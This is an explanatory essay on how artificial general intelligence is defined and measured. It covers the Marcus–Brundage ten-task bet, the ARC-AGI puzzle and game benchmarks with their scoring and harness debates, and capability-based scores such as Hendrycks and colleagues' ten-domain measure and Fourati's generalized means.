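The "AI effect" is people's habit of no longer thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as mere computation, and the historian Pamela McCorduck described the effect in a 2004 book.

There is some experimental evidence of a motive for replacing a passed test. Stanford's business school describes a study in which Monin and Santoro gave about half of 800 people an article about the AI revolution and the rest an article about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality.

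The experiment shows that news about AI can change what people regard as essentially human. But it is only indirect evidence about tests, because the participants were rating human traits and were not the researchers who decide when a benchmark has stopped being useful.

Nguyen attributes the changing tests to the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence, not to vanity. The field's founders never defined the term, since the Dartmouth proposal was mainly a request for money. Different groups of researchers each took up a different ability, such as reasoning or using language, and judged progress by their own standards. When a machine acquired one of these abilities, researchers had no agreed way to tell how much of intelligence that ability made up.

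Béchard, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that human abilities are uneven too, because people reason adaptably but the size of the skull limits how much they can store. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a machine with no weak spots, since every person has some. It is less effective against a critic who points to a particular weakness, such as poor long-term memory, that would stop a machine from doing most jobs.

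Financial incentives can move the threshold in either direction. Musser writes that the leading labs are now trying to erase the boundary between people and machines that the field once worked to maintain. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, he also promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips his company sells, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). A company may also gain from saying that AGI is still to come, for example if investors are paying for the promise of it or a regulation would take effect when it arrived.

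Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the enthusiasts have changed the standard. They say that people who announce AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with the real-world flexibility that was historically central to the idea. Sceptics also have a stake, since a well-known critic of AI would be embarrassed to declare that AGI had arrived. These interests are a reason to ask who wrote the definition and who decides whether a system has met it, though they do not make either side's claims false.

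### A concept people may never agree on

Evidence might never settle some of the disagreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the phrase "essentially contested concepts" for terms that both describe and evaluate, so that competent people will always apply them differently. Most of these terms come from politics, art and morality. For example, two critics can agree on every physical fact about a pile of bricks in a gallery and still disagree about whether it is art.

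Aguilera Briones argues that general intelligence resembles what Gallie called essentially contested concepts in several ways. Calling something intelligent is partly praise. The concept has many components, people revise it as new cases come up, and rival camps know that others use it differently. Gallie's full account also requires the camps to recognise a common example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. The human mind is an obvious candidate, since most definitions of AGI use people as the standard.

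If the argument is right, better evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute. The reaction to a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 fits this. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model did but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* finds a similar view in Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, and the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who both think that what counts as intelligence depends heavily on context.

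People who disagree about a concept can still agree to use a measurement. Election officials use a fixed age to decide who may vote, though nobody thinks people become mature overnight on their eighteenth birthday. Researchers could agree to report how fast a system learns an unfamiliar game, or how often it answers sixteen easy questions correctly in a row, without settling whether a high score amounts to general intelligence.

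In Nguyen's account, four conflicting verdicts on language models were about different things. The Microsoft team was talking about performance, while Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks the models are intelligent, was talking about behaviour. Yann LeCun, who rates current AI below a house cat, meant reasoning and planning, and the critics of benchmark targeting meant efficiency. If each had used a different word, some of them might have found that they did not disagree.

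A voting age works because a legislature chose it for one purpose, but definitions of AGI serve several, as Aguilera Briones points out. A forecaster wants a definition that follows measurable trends, and a regulator who wants early warning will accept some false alarms. A court deciding whether a contract's terms apply needs a clear yes or no. A measurement that suits one of them may be useless to another, and if its makers call it a test for AGI, people will argue again about whether it is one.

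### Honest revisions and moved goalposts

To tell an honest revision from moving the goalposts, it helps to ask whether the people who proposed the test said beforehand what a pass would mean, and whether those who want to replace it name the flaw that the new test corrects.

The flaw has to be one that some machine could avoid. Practice on similar sentences counts as a flaw, because researchers could test a machine that had not practised on them. The objection that a machine is "only computation" doesn't count, because it would apply to any computer program, however capable. Aguilera Briones adds that anyone revising a test should record what changed, keep earlier results understandable and apply the revision only to future results.

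By this standard, the way researchers dropped chess as a test looks mixed. The test had a real flaw, but the later claim that nobody had expected chess to require general intelligence misrepresented what people had said. Humanity's Last Exam does better, because it stated before models did well on it that a high score would not by itself show AGI. A saturated benchmark can be replaced even if it has no flaw, as long as nobody claims that the old scores no longer count.

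It is surprisingly hard to say in advance what a pass would mean. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews ten predictions she had made about what AI would do that year. She thought one of them, about a mathematics journal, had clearly come true, but it turned out to be more ambiguous.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, put their terms in writing on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In shortened form, the tasks are:

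1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists and jokes, and summarise it and answer questions about it without inventing anything.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it, including about what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
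5. Write persuasive legal briefs without citing cases that don't exist.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, again with little or no human help.
9. Make discoveries that change a science and could win a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
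10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The first four tasks are meant for ordinary adults, the next two for experts and the last four for the most able people in a field. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robot hardware. They allow some tailoring of a system to a task, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

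A standard agreed beforehand as strong evidence of generality, such as at least eight successes in ten tasks, is harder to reach by targeted training than a pass on a single test. If such training gave a non-general system a 60% chance at each task, independently of the others, the system would reach eight about 17% of the time. If a general system had a 95% chance at each, reaching eight would raise the probability of generality from 10% to about 40%, whereas passing a single task would raise it to about 15%.

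Marcus and Brundage have since changed the proof task. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its setup and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. Marcus and Brundage then limited it mainly to proofs that use theorems and definitions already in computer-readable libraries. A system must now succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The change is a good example of an honest revision because they published it well before the deadline, said who had objected, and described it as a softening.

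As of December 2026, the bet is still open. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that a group of 54 forecasters at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's own forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But he is a party to the bet, and he posted this on the day OpenAI released Astra, calling his comments very tentative. The judges will decide the outcome, which may take them months.

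AI now looks close to completing some of the tasks. Astra formalised OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, and Kelly and colleagues mention a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A few famous proofs fall short of 20 papers out of 20, but they suggest that the proof task is within reach. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are similarly strong evidence that the video game task is within reach, although that benchmark's small puzzle worlds are very different from "almost any" new game. The Navier–Stokes proof might also count as a discovery, if the judges accept mathematics as a science and decide that people contributed little enough.

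Passing the tasks involving films, novels, obituaries, briefs and code depends more on words such as "reliably" and "without". One excellent obituary would not be enough, because the next might contain an invented fact. Marcus's main doubt about Astra is likewise how robust its abilities are. The results for the books and screenplays will depend on the judges' taste.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence. It points out that he helped write the definition of AGI from Hendrycks and colleagues, and says he then shifted the debate to the ten tasks. The dates don't support this, since the bet that set the tasks is from 2024 and the definition is from 2025. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks require much more than human-level ability. A system that did the first six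 and the proof task would have done only seven, and would still need to produce work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel.

Hardly any human could complete eight of the tasks, so a machine that matched a typical educated adult in everything would lose the bet. This also undermines the assumption that a general system would nearly always pass. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being general, and that only 10% of general systems and 1% of others could complete eight tasks. Failing would then lower the probability that it is general from 10% to about 9%. When Huang announced AGI, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". That was true, and it was reasonable to cite the list as an example of a stated standard. But in 2024 Marcus and Brundage had said only what success would show, so Astra's failure to meet the list shouldn't be treated as proof that AGI has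 not arrived.

Forrester says it published its AGI criteria in August 2025, more than a year before Astra, so it can't have fitted them to the result. Its first stage of AGI requires a system to carry out related tasks over days, notice gaps in its own knowledge, and refine its actions using memory and self-critique. But the system only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is a weak requirement for general intelligence.

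## The ARC-AGI tests and the rule by which they change

Marcus and Brundage chose their ten tasks by judgement, and other people could reasonably have chosen differently. One way to avoid the choice is to define intelligence over every possible task. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, tried this in 2007 with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. François Chollet thought such definitions measured the wrong thing, and he built the first ARC-AGI test to measure what he thought they missed.

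### Universal intelligence and Chollet's reply

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with new observations and a reward, such as a maze or a game of chess. They call the quantity universal intelligence and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it is small for noughts and crosses and large for a stock market. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so one that needs a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits counts for about a millionth. Simple environments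 therefore count the most, but a chess computer that can do nothing else scores close to zero.

Nobody can calculate this score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general way to compute K. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter program, including some that never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so two people using different languages could rank the same two agents differently. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated the score by testing agents on a random sample of programs, but they still had to pick a language.

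In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objected that V measures only skill, and that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. This objection would apply even if the sum were easy to compute. He also saw little point in averaging over every computable environment, since human intelligence is specialised for the world people live in.

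His own measure divides by what the system was given. Leaving out some weighting terms, it is the average, over the tasks that the system learns to a set level of skill, of

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

By Chollet's measure, if two systems learn an equally unfamiliar task equally well, but one needs four times as much prior knowledge and practice combined, it counts as a quarter as intelligent on that task. His full formula can't be calculated exactly because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. As a practical substitute, he designed puzzles that limit both prior knowledge and practice. Every puzzle is new, the solver sees only a few examples, and the only knowledge required is the basic grasp of objects, shapes and numbers that young children have.

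### The grid puzzles

In one published puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each example shows a 3×3 grid of coloured and black squares and a 9×9 grid made from it. After comparing a few examples, most people notice that the large grid has a complete copy of the small grid wherever the small grid has a coloured square, and a black block wherever it has a black square. The solver then gets a new small grid and has to draw the large one with every square correct. If the new grid has six coloured squares, for example, the solver has to draw six copies of it in the right places, which makes 36 coloured squares out of 81.

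People need about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle in the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version and comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, the tests' current organizer. AI did badly for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20%. Developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score in early 2024 was still around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored 5% earlier that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. o3 had trained on the public puzzles, but the test used different ones.

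ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles require several steps or a combination of rules and take people about five minutes each. eWeek reported that a human panel averaged 60% and o1-pro, another OpenAI reasoning model, scored 1%. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

AI systems now score close to the maximum on this version too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to results released on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Competition systems must run without internet access, so they can't use the large commercial models.

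ARC Prize had kept the test puzzles secret, but this did not prevent targeted practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. In Chollet's terms, this practice greatly increases the model's experience, but the score doesn't account for the increase.

ARC Prize believes this happened with both versions, whether or not developers intended it. One piece of evidence is the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions don't say which colour each number stands for. Yet Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. The model had clearly learned from a good deal of ARC material, but this doesn't show how much the material raised its score.

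### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

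ARC Prize changed the format partly in response to the practice problem. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 secret ones are harder and deliberately different. ARC Prize also wanted to test more than finding a rule in a set of examples. Players have to explore to get information, guess what the goal is and revise a plan that fails.

To find out how well people play the games, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who tried 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two completed it.

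ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, and most individuals did much worse. In the records for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

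An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. An AI that takes 20, 40 and 20 actions on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%. Very efficient play can't make up for unfinished levels, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total is the average over all games. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 115% cap on a level's score, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the limit.

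The baseline for each level was at first the second-best player. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that it became the median player on 14 April, because one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that skill alone could not match. The median includes only people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

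For this reason momom2, a commenter on an online forum, calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The complaint is fair to the headline, since a typical visitor to the testing centre did not score 100%. But the best model at launch still scored only 0.5%, about a hundredth of OpenAI's estimate for people. The model played the secret games, which are harder than the public ones, but this can't explain much of the gap, because a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the secret ones.

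### From half a percent to full marks

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with two very different scores, one on each of two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the model maker's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal.

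| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Success on the grid puzzles does not guarantee success on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A system from Tufa Labs had the best score on the games in the 2026 competition, 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

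Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level, using 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that writes its own search programs. In one run on the public games, the system cleared 143 of 183 levels, typically using about three-quarters of the baseline number of actions, but scored only 59.4% overall. It probably lost most of its points on the 40 levels it never finished. The squared ratio, the most elaborate part of the scoring, seems to matter less than whether a system works out the rules at all.

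The paper's subtitle attributes success on the games to perception rather than planning, which would be a problem for a test meant to measure reasoning. ARC Prize has some evidence against this, since the same model could fail a game in the plain set-up and nearly master it with a different harness, even though it received the images in the same format.

### Is memory part of the test?

ARC Prize originally excluded elaborate harnesses from its official scores because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software around it. Its early tests supported this decision. A team at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

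In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness was making its models forget their earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out again why it had made those moves. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

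OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the model's reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress. But ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested Astra on secret games.

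Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he said general settings were fair to use if their makers had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could turn them on. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for these games, so the Duke results are not a good argument against it.

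The human testers' conditions are a useful guide to what a fair test would allow. The testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which is roughly what a model can do when its reasoning is preserved. They had no notebook and could not run code, so a model given a place to write and run programs has something they lacked. On this comparison, Astra's 99.9% is the fairer score to compare with the human baseline.

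ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. That ability is useful, since people rely on it when they hand a project to a colleague, and models differ in it. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapter. However, a low score in the standard harness is weak evidence that a model can't learn an unfamiliar game, because the model may have learned it and then lost what it learned.

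At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. The adapter gave no hints about the games, so Astra must already have been able to work the games out. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at all six settings, and its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best run in the standard harness.

Competition entrants have found other ways to supply memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on a freely available model, that records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. The memory is clearly an aid that an engineer added, but the system still had to decide what to record and when a guess was wrong.

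The adapter keeps a model's reasoning only within a game, so the scores don't measure whether Astra would play better next week for having played today, as most people probably would. They also cover only part of Chollet's definition, because they are based on the actions a model takes in a game and not on what it learned beforehand. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games with no penalty in the formula. ARC Prize tries to discount such training, but it can't inspect everything that went into a commercial model.

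People are still far more cost-efficient. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, if it covered the 55 games of the secret set once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### The residual gap

ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Like Chollet, it defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns compared with people. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) said its designers would keep looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and that AGI would have arrived when they could find no more. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as AI improves. The makers therefore announced in advance that they would replace a passed test, which few other test makers have done.

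ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model a major advance but declined to call it AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real problems.

One could object that a series run like this can only ever lead to the conclusion that AGI has not yet been reached. Its designers choose tasks that AI fails, then release a new version when it succeeds. ARC Prize invited this suspicion when it released its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If failing the games was such good evidence that AGI was absent, it seems unfair for passing them to count for so little.

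A partial answer is that a failure can be stronger evidence than a pass, since a system that can learn whatever people can should manage an easy game. But this holds only if the failure comes from the model's own limits. OpenAI's experiment suggests that some failures in the standard harness happened because the model's reasoning had been deleted, which makes the "receipt" less convincing than it looked in the spring. The models of that time might well have failed anyway, since even the later and stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the experiment's settings.

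The rule allows the series to end only when the designers have searched for suitable tasks and found none. They might find none because no such tasks exist or because they did not look hard enough, and without a stopping point they can always go on looking. It would help if ARC Prize set one in advance, for instance by committing to declare the gap closed if a stated number of designers find nothing in a year.

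Short tasks that ordinary people can do and the best AI can't are evidently getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted no more than 15 months, since Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% by June 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if the Provider Adapter counts. The versions differ too much for these periods to form a neat trend.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. This could be hard to reconcile with the rule that the tasks be easy for people. Members of the public could finish the games in a few minutes, but most people rarely have a new idea, so a task that demands one might not pass the same check with ten visitors to a testing centre. If it doesn't, an AI that fails ARC-AGI-4 may be doing no worse than most of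 the people who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3.

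## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out an unfamiliar puzzle or game. People also remember last week's conversations, follow films and guess what others are thinking, and a system could do well on the tests while doing badly at all of these. Some researchers have therefore started from a list of human mental abilities, planning to test AI on each one and combine the results into a verdict. That verdict depends on which abilities they list and, to a surprising degree, on which kind of average they use.

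### A grid without a test

Morris and colleagues filled in their *Levels of AGI* grid of performance and generality with examples from 2023 and earlier, including these:

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| Emerging | Unskilled person, or slightly better | SHRDLU, a 1971 language program | ChatGPT |
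| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most mental tasks. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it was weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

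Morris and colleagues did not say how many tasks count as "most". They expected the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 85% of the tasks would be Competent if "most" meant at least 80%, but Emerging if it meant at least 90%. They did not choose the tasks either. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers could keep adding to, and thought it should cover learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

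Without the benchmark, rating a current model is a matter of judgement. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 version of the paper rates no system as Competent AGI. He considers current systems superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at programming tasks that take several hours. But these strengths alone can't raise a general system's level, because the level depends on how many weak areas remain.

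"Emerging AGI" is also a confusing name for a system that performs at about the level of an unskilled person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes Morris and colleagues as denying that language models had reached any level of genuine AGI, although their grid labels ChatGPT "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones worries that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to Google DeepMind.

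### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues did produce a number. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving many people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If people who are good at one memory test tend to be good at another, for example, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory has three layers, with a single general factor, called g, at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

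*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, which AI researchers have largely ignored. The new score doesn't measure g, though, because g describes how scores on different tests correlate across a large group of test-takers, and that can't be calculated from one machine's results.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, in a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical abilities, split long-term memory into storing and retrieving, and ended up with ten domains worth ten points each.

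| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 58 |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for deduction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to a rule that changes without warning. In one question about what other people know, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy crisps and walks to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 lost two points on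 induction and the point for adapting.

To test memory storage, a person tells the system something and asks about it later. They might share a draft novel, for example, and ask the system to summarise its ending the next day. Both models scored zero. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't learn anything lasting from use and starts each session afresh.

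Published totals for GPT-5 differ by a point. The paper's current version gives 58%, while the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues, Hiscott and co-author Khoja all give 57%. The difference seems to come from working memory, which gets five points in the paper's summary but only four in its detailed breakdown: two for text, none for sound, one for images and one for combining the senses.

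The choice of domains matters more than this discrepancy. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept long-term memory as one domain and weighted storage and retrieval equally within it, GPT-5 would have scored 62%. The points within domains are also debatable. Planning a trip to three cities around flights and a friend's schedule earns one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

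Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for a group of people, so it is also unclear what a person would score. Their definition refers to a well-educated adult, but 100% stands for mastery of everything on the list, which a university degree does not guarantee. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of graduates would know neither. GPT-5's total of 58% therefore doesn't mean that it had 58% of a typical graduate's abilities.

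The score is based on a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for particular questions, but it also means that two graders may disagree.

Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the 2025 figures. The current leaders would surely do better than GPT-5. Astra's success at games that come without instructions suggests that it would score higher on induction and adapting. Vision may have improved less, since most of the leading models' mistakes on Google's exam of easy questions came from misreading pictures.

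Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. They thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough, roughly as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% overall by the end of 2028. A model with full marks in everything else would need more than half marks for memory storage to score that high.

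### How the average decides the verdict

A plain average lets a strength make up for a weakness, however severe. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system which can't remember anything new isn't general, whatever its other scores. He replaces the plain average with a family of averages that mathematicians call generalized means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is

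Mₚ = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. Suppose a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, so that its arithmetic mean is 50. With p = 0.5, the formula takes the square roots of the scores, 9.49 and 3.16, averages them to get 6.32, and squares the result to get 40. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so the geometric mean is used instead. This is the nth root of the product of the n scores, or 30 in the example. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is 18. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

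Fourati applied the formula to the published scores, using the 58% version for GPT-5. His combined measure is the average of Mₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1, or

½ ∫ Mₚ dp, taken from p = −1 to p = 1

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Combined measure | 7% | 24% |

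Depending on the scoring rule, the same test results put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, about a quarter of the way, or at zero. GPT-4 has four scores of zero and does even worse under the stricter rules.

The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati treats a score of zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%. To avoid this, he replaces any zero with a tiny floor value of 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. With the other scores written as fractions, the product is

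0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 9.07 × 10⁻⁹

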